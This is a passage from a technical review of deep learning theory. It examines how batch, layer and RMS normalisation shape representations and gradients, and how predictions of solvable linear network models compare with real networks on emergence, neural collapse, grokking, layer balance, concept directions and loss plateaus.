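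Normalisation can separate similar examples. Suppose two hidden units have the values (1, 0.1) for one example and (1, −0.1) for another. These vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each unit by its root mean square over the two examples turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

In a deep random network each layer has a milder version of this effect. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, prove that the expected distance from perfectly perpendicular examples after ℓ layers is at most

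2(1 − 2α/3)^ℓ + 3n/(α√m).

Here n is the batch size and α is now a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the hidden values in every layer. The proof assumes that such a bound exists and that the weights are Gaussian. The first term vanishes as depth grows, and the second as width grows. But α can be at most 1/√n and the distance is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only if m exceeds 9n³, or 9,000 units for a batch of 10. In the simulations, two examples became nearly perpendicular at a width of just 32.

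### Exploding gradients

The same mechanism makes a normalised network sensitive to small changes. In the example, normalisation multiplied the difference of 0.2 between the two examples by ten, and it multiplies the gradient for that unit by a similar factor. Yang and colleagues calculate the effect for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian starting weights and no residual connections. With linear units and batches of B examples, the squared gradient grows on its way back through each layer by a factor of

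(B − 2)/(B − 3).

| Units | Batch size | Growth per layer | Growth over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8 | 1.2 | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Linear | 32 | 1.034 | 30 |
| Linear | 128 | 1.008 | 2.2 |
| ReLU | very large | 1.467 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

No activation function has a smaller growth factor than the linear one, so a linear theory badly underestimates this problem for ReLU networks. Changing the variance of the initial weights does not help, because normalisation cancels the change. Yang and colleagues also find that the gradients become much more even after a single training step, provided that step does not cause an overflow.

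In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) show that a linear network with batch normalisation can avoid the gradient explosion. They start every layer as a random orthogonal matrix, make the batch size equal to the width, and require linearly independent inputs. Each layer then brings the examples closer to perpendicular, and the deviation shrinks exponentially with depth. Once the examples are exactly perpendicular and equally long, an orthogonal matrix keeps them so, and every hidden unit already has the right size, so normalisation changes nothing. The total growth of the gradient therefore stays bounded however deep the network is.

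Their bound on the average logarithm of the gradient's size is proportional to the fifth power of the width. For 100 units that is 10¹⁰ times a constant, so although the theorem shows that the bound does not depend on depth, it gives no useful estimate of the gradient's size. In experiments on CIFAR-10, with a width and batch size of 100, linear networks of different depths trained at nearly the same speed. The gradients exploded when the batch contained repeated images, which violate the condition on the inputs. Activation functions such as tanh disturb the perpendicular arrangement, and Meterez and colleagues had to make them closer to linear in deeper layers to stop the gradients exploding.

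These theorems describe networks at the start of training. The convergence results above cover training itself, but the explicit models among them have only one layer of weights before the normalisation. Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2025 theory describes deep linear networks over many training steps, but it does not cover normalisation.

### Batch normalisation is not whitening

Batch normalisation does not justify the assumption of white inputs, even for the hidden layers, because it adjusts only the variance of each unit and ignores the correlations between units. It has the same effect as whitening on two uncorrelated units with variances 4 and 0.25, but it changes nothing for two units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, whose covariance keeps its eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. A network would therefore still train slowly on the two strongly correlated side lengths in the rectangle task.

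Ioffe and Szegedy considered full whitening and rejected it. Each step would require computing the inverse square root of a covariance matrix, along with the derivatives of that inverse square root, and the covariance matrix has no inverse when a batch has fewer examples than units. Full whitening would keep the hidden values at full rank m, whereas the theorem for batch normalisation guarantees only a rank of order √m. However, repeated batch normalisation comes close to whitening over many random layers, because the examples become nearly perpendicular.

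Separating examples also has a drawback, because it hides which ones were similar. Wadia and colleagues blamed the same loss of information for the harm whitening can do to generalisation. The experiments on rank and orthogonality show that separated examples help a deep network start training, but not that it will predict better on new data.

### Layer and RMS normalisation

Language models mostly use methods that normalise each example separately. RMS normalisation divides the vector h of m hidden values by its root mean square, √(‖h‖²/m). Layer normalisation first subtracts the average of the m values. Neither method uses the rest of the batch, so both work the same way during and after training. A trained network with these layers is therefore still nonlinear, even without activation functions.

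The scalar network shows the difference. With one hidden unit, RMS normalisation turns ax into 1 or −1, so the size of the input disappears along with the size of a. Batch normalisation would have preserved the differences between inputs. (Layer normalisation turns a single unit into zero.)

The effect can be much weaker when inputs have many entries. The length of a Gaussian vector with 1,000 independent entries typically varies by only about 2 per cent, so RMS normalisation divides every example by nearly the same number. *Order and Chaos* (2019) shows that in the lazy infinite-width limit, layer normalisation after a hidden layer has the same effect as shifting and rescaling the activation function. For a linear unit and inputs of equal length, this only multiplies the output by a constant. The linear theory could then be a good approximation, but real inputs and hidden signals often vary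 in length.

When they do, normalisation can replace an activation function. To solve the product task, let the hidden layer compute the pair (x1 + x2, 1), using a bias for the second entry, and divide the pair by its length. The second entry becomes 1/√5 if the two inputs agree and 1 if they differ, so

x1x2 = 2.618 − 3.618/√((x1 + x2)² + 1)

on all four inputs. The bias is essential. Without biases, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the normalised vector, so the network can represent only odd functions.

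*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to show how much such networks can represent. For any m distinct examples (m now counts examples) and any labels, some network with three units per layer, no activation functions and a number of normalisation layers proportional to m classifies them all correctly. The proof places the examples on a line and shifts them so that two with the same label are equally far from zero on opposite sides. It then gives every point the same second coordinate and projects the points onto a circle. The chosen pair still have the same second coordinate as each other, so keeping only that coordinate merges them into one point. Repeating this leaves a single point for each class.

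Layer normalisation is not a harmless detail, because the theorem shows that it lets a linear network fit arbitrary labels, which a plain linear network cannot do at any depth. The theorem does not show whether gradient descent finds the necessary weights, and fitting a million examples this way could take on the order of a million layers. Ni and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that dividing the units into groups and normalising each group separately makes the layer more nonlinear.

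Scale invariance also takes a different form under layer and RMS normalisation. If either directly follows a weight matrix without a bias, multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number has no effect, but multiplying one row does. Gradient flow then conserves the matrix's Frobenius norm, and finite steps increase it. RMS normalisation also commutes with rotations of the hidden layer, so the choice of R matters no more than in a plain network. Many language models, however, normalise a running sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks. Rescaling one matrix then changes its share of the sum, so the argument for scale invariance applies to all the contributions together, not to each matrix separately.

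## Predictions tested on ordinary networks

An ordinary image classifier or language model has nonlinear activation functions, inputs that are far from white, finite training steps, and usually cross-entropy loss and some form of normalisation. No theorem about deep linear networks applies to it directly, but the theory's predictions can still be right. They may match an experiment qualitatively, for example by predicting that learning has plateaus or that a network learns frequent patterns first, or quantitatively, by giving the right times or errors. A quantitative match is much stronger evidence, unless it depends on a constant fitted to the experiment.

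### Sudden acquisition of skills

A network sometimes gains a new ability quite suddenly as its training time, data or size increases, which researchers call emergence. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues study this with five parity tasks, or skills, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). Each example has 32 random bits and a code that selects one skill. Each skill has its own three bits, and the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones among the selected skill's bits is even or odd. Skill k appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.6).

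These are three-bit versions of the product task, so no single input correlates with the answer and a plain linear network would learn nothing. Nam and colleagues therefore give their solvable model the parities as ready-made inputs. Let gk be 1 or −1 on examples of skill k, depending on the parity, and 0 on all other examples. The model is

f = a1b1g1 + a2b2g2 + …

At most one gk is nonzero for any example, so the modes separate. The input variance of mode k is the share pk of examples that belong to skill k. If S is the size of the correct outputs and the two layers start equal, the strength u = akbk follows the familiar equation for non-white inputs with shared eigenvectors:

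du/dt = 2pk·u(S − u)/τ.

Nam and colleagues compare it with a network of 1,000 ReLU units that has to learn the parities itself. To allow for this, they first trained a network on a single skill and found that the formula fitted its learning curve when slowed down by a factor of 22. In the same way, they estimated that a network needs about 800 examples and four hidden units to learn one skill. They then used these three constants to predict how networks would learn all five skills.

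| Skill | Share of examples | Learning time (first skill = 1) | Data set needed | Hidden units needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13 | 17,700 | 20 |

The skills appeared at about the predicted times, data set sizes and widths. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several hidden units contribute to a skill and some of them learn slowly. Skills also appeared more abruptly than predicted as the amount of data increased. The results for width varied a lot between runs, since some networks used their few units on rarer skills.

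The predicted times agree numerically with the results, but the fitted constants set their absolute scale. Without the factor of 22, every predicted time would be far too short. The ratios between the times do not depend on that constant, but they cannot distinguish the layered model from a single-layer model with the same ready-made inputs. The single-layer model also takes a time proportional to 1/pk to learn skill k, so it predicts the same ratios.

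Only the shape of the curves distinguishes the two models. When the first skill is half-learned, a single layer that starts from zero has learned 20 per cent of the second skill. The layered model has learned 1 per cent if every skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength. The ReLU network's curves had a long delay and then a sudden rise, like the layered model's. Nam and colleagues measure performance by the correlation between the network's output and the correct parity. This measure is smooth, which matters because some researchers suspect that emergence can be an artefact of how one measures performance.

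They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on five such skills. The time each skill took to reach 5 per cent of its final strength grew as the predicted power of k. This extends the result to a very different architecture, but a single-layer model would again predict the same power.

### Neural collapse

Late in the training of an image classifier, the last hidden layer often becomes very regular. All training images of a class have nearly the same hidden vector, and the vectors for different classes are equally long and equally far apart. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse in 2020. In ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections, the vectors for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 converge to ten perpendicular directions, apart from a shift by their overall mean. With that mean subtracted, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/9.

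Nam and colleagues explain this in their position paper with a two-layer linear network. The explanation is simplest in the unconstrained feature model, which ignores the images and trains each sample's hidden vector as a free parameter. This amounts to a linear network with one input unit per sample, where the columns of W1 are the hidden vectors. A perfect fit means W2W1 = Y, where each column of Y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

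If the weights start very small, the layers stay almost balanced, so W1W1ᵀ = W2ᵀW2 and

YYᵀ = W2W1W1ᵀW2ᵀ = (W2W2ᵀ)².

With n samples in c equally large classes, YYᵀ is n/c times the identity. The rows of W2 must therefore be perpendicular and equally long. Balance also confines the hidden vectors to the span of these rows, where the only vector giving the right output is a multiple of the row for the correct class. All samples of a class therefore share one hidden vector.

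The derivation predicts the final angles without a fitted constant, although ResNet18 breaks nearly every assumption behind it. However, it describes only the end of training and only the training images. It also assumes that the earlier layers can produce any hidden vectors, which leaves out how a network processes an image. Small starting weights and weight decay can both balance the layers of a linear network, so we cannot tell from the final structure which of the two was responsible.

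### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training data early but perform well on new data only much later. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks and called it grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that such a network first trains lazily, fitting the data with its initial features, and only later learns useful features.

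Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network with a slightly quadratic activation function, which has to learn the square of one direction in a D-dimensional input. Lazy training needs on the order of D² samples, but a network that learns features can succeed with far fewer. At sample sizes between these two, the lazy solution fits the training data but fails on new data. Kumar and colleagues split the test error into parts and found that the network first fits a misleading linear function, which raises the test error, and its weights turn towards the right direction only later.

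Earlier explanations of late generalisation relied on weight decay gradually shrinking the weights. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample, a network with 100 hidden units that learns addition modulo 23 from 90 per cent of all pairs. It generalises late under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while its weights grow.

If lazy training causes the delay, making training richer should remove it. Kumar and colleagues multiply the network's output by a constant α. A smaller α forces the weights to change more, just as a smaller ratio of starting weights to target does in a linear network. On MNIST, with starting weights large enough to cause a delay, reducing α gradually shortened the delay and then removed it. Reducing α had the same effect in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. These results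 agree qualitatively with the theory across several architectures, but the theory gives no formula for the length of the delay.

Changing α also changes the size of the gradients, so in the transformer experiment Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction is right for squared loss and plain gradient descent but not for cross-entropy and AdamW. AdamW already adjusts for the size of the gradients, so at α = 0.15 the correction would only make the learning rate 44 times larger and strengthen the weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the effect reversed, and a smaller α delayed generalisation. They also found that the features changed throughout training, with no separate lazy phase.

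This objection does not affect the experiments with plain gradient descent. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the original account with a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then slowly drifts towards the rich one. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also links grokking to feature learning, but describes feature learning as slow and continuous rather than a sudden switch.

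Delayed generalisation can occur without a hidden layer, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves for ridge regression. Suppose a single-layer model is trained on 50 samples in 100 dimensions. It can fit the data within a few tens of τ, but only weight decay affects the weights along the 50 directions that the samples do not cover. At a weight decay of 0.01, those weights take 69τ to halve. If they start large, the test error stays high long after the training error has become small. A delay on its own is therefore not evidence of a change from lazy to rich training. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation of delayed generalisation.

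### Rescaling the layers

Changing the balance between layers is another way to control feature learning, but the linear theory predicts the wrong direction of the effect for ReLU networks. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a linear network with one hidden unit and compares it with ReLU networks. In both, gradient flow conserves the balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In the linear network, making the second layer's weights much larger than the first's makes training lazy, as a large positive λ does for λ-balanced weights. In a ReLU network, the same imbalance can produce the fastest feature learning.

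When the second layer is large, most of the learning happens in the small first layer, whose weight vectors change direction quickly. This hardly affects the neural tangent kernel in a linear network. In a ReLU network, however, turning a weight vector also changes which samples activate the unit, so the kernel changes even though the weights move very little.

Kunin and colleagues confirmed this with two-layer ReLU networks trained to match a smaller ReLU network on 100-dimensional inputs. Test error was lowest in networks with small weights overall but relatively large weights in the second layer. The researchers also report that giving the later layers larger weights shortened the delay before a transformer generalised on modular arithmetic. The linear theory identified the right quantity to adjust, but without the ReLU analysis, one would have expected balanced layers to learn features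 fastest.

### Directions that represent concepts

Many methods for interpreting neural networks assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of hidden activations. In *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), Yang, Saxe and Latham ask how such directions form during training. Their data vary in shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). They subtract the average hidden vector for red circles from the average for red squares, do the same for blue, and call the cosine between the two differences the abstraction. An abstraction of 1 means that the same direction represents shape in both colours.

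Abstraction affects how well a linear classifier transfers. Suppose a shape classifier trained on red objects misclassifies 2.3 per cent of blue ones when abstraction is perfect. If abstraction falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the error rate rises to 16 per cent.

In the linear theory, shape is one mode, and the interaction between shape and colour is another. Let ν be the ratio of the interaction's squared size to that of shape, so the abstraction is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a network with L weight matrices, Yang and colleagues find that ν in the last hidden layer ends at

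νx^(1/L) · νy^(1−1/L),

where νx and νy are the ratios in the inputs and the targets. If the abstraction is 0.33 in the inputs and 0.85 in the targets, it ends at 0.67 with two weight matrices and at 0.81 with seven. Small starting weights can make it rise almost to 1 on the way, because the network learns the stronger shape mode well before the interaction. The derivation assumes gradient flow, symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its best value for the current hidden layer. For deeper networks, it also assumes that the layers grow equally.

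The test used small convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on 1,000 pictures of coloured objects for each combination of shape and colour. Across 20 random initialisations, smaller starting weights gave a higher peak in abstraction, deeper networks ended with higher abstraction, and later layers had more abstraction than earlier ones. All three trends agree with the theory only qualitatively.

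Yang and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. An activation function shaped like tanh gives nearly the same result as the linear theory, but ReLU can give a very different one. If the targets contain no interaction, the linear theory predicts perfect abstraction for any inputs. With ReLU, abstraction is perfect only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape signal, and it approaches −1 when the interaction is far stronger.

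The extended theory also predicts that activation functions weaken abstraction. Yang and colleagues tested this on two pretrained transformers, the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, by removing the activation function from the block just before the layer they measured. In DINOv3, abstraction improved or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4, abstraction improved for all 18 language pairs tested, each with 80 translated word pairs. Linear classifiers transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 language pairs, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

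These results support only the nonlinear extension, because the linear formula has no activation function to remove. The proof covers ReLU and a tanh-like function, but these models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. In the unmodified DINOv3, abstraction increases from layer to layer, which gives the linear theory some support.

### Plateaus in other architectures

The staircase in the loss of a linear network comes from a path that passes near one saddle after another. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that many other networks can follow such a path. Their theory treats hidden units, convolutional filters and attention heads alike as units whose contributions add up. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text.)

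Copying a unit in a narrow network and dividing its output weight between the two copies gives a wider network that computes the same function. If the narrow network's gradients were zero, the wider network's are too. The best solution for a narrow network is therefore a point of zero gradient in every wider one, and usually a saddle. One example is the earlier target diag(3, 1), where the minimum for one hidden unit was a saddle for two. Two identical units also stay identical under gradient flow, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.

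The architecture determines what keeps the network near these narrow solutions. In a linear network, all units grow fastest along the strongest mode. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, a unit with a small initial lead outgrows the others, because growth near zero roughly follows dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1, so the first goes from being 11 per cent larger to more than 100 times larger. Under the exponential growth of a linear network, the lead would have stayed at 11 per cent.

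This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues checked in simulations with three modes.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | little effect | shorter plateaus |
| Equal mode strengths | only the first plateau remains | shorter plateaus, but they remain |

The simulations confirmed all four predictions. They also showed that plateaus alone are weak evidence for the linear theory, because attention produces them by a different mechanism. One has to change the width or the data to tell which mechanism caused a plateau.

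Some networks probably have no such sequence of saddles. A tanh network with small weights initially behaves like a linear one, but as its weights grow, units that point in the same direction no longer act as a single unit. The 2013 tanh experiment is consistent with this because a linear solution existed and only the approximate timing mattered. Zhang and colleagues analyse training in two-layer networks and rely on a conjecture and simulations for deeper ones.

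### Are solvable models worth the effort?

In their position paper, Nam and colleagues' best argument for starting with layered linear models is that these models work as control experiments, because a phenomenon that appears without activation functions does not need them. Their example is grokking, which researchers had at first linked to the peculiarities of arithmetic data. They concede that some phenomena may need nonlinearity. A further difficulty is that a phenomenon can occur in both linear and nonlinear networks but respond differently to the same change, as the results on layer balance and abstraction show.

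Simon and colleagues make a broader case for solvable models as part of an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They argue that although deep learning is complex, researchers can record every weight and gradient and repeat any experiment. A mechanism found in a solvable model is therefore easy to look for in a real network. They also want researchers to state clearly where the theory stops working and eventually explain its temporary assumptions from first principles.

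*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Its main complaint is that the field mostly explains results that people already know. The reviewer makes an exception for the transfer of learning rates between widths, but thinks one could also find this by experiment or with simple toy models. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm inside any particular network.

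The complaint that theory explains results only after the fact applies to neural collapse and grokking, which researchers observed before they had these explanations. It applies less well to the effect of width on attention and the improvement from removing activation functions in Gemma 4, both of which followed from theory. But the first of these results comes from small simulations and the second is a gain of about one percentage point, so neither is strong evidence that the theory is useful.

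A few days later, the reviewer partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. After reading more work on infinitely wide networks, the reviewer concluded that at least one line of theory had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. The reviewer still thought that a theory of why trained networks generalise, and of which features they learn, was far off. Deep linear networks did not prompt this change, although the reviewer had said in a comment reply that a toy linear network is enough to derive much of the learning-rate result.

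Another commenter suggested instead that if a sophisticated theory of training explains so little about large language models, the missing part may lie in the structure of the data. The parity experiment gives this some support, because its solvable model could predict when each skill would appear only after Nam and colleagues had specified the skills.
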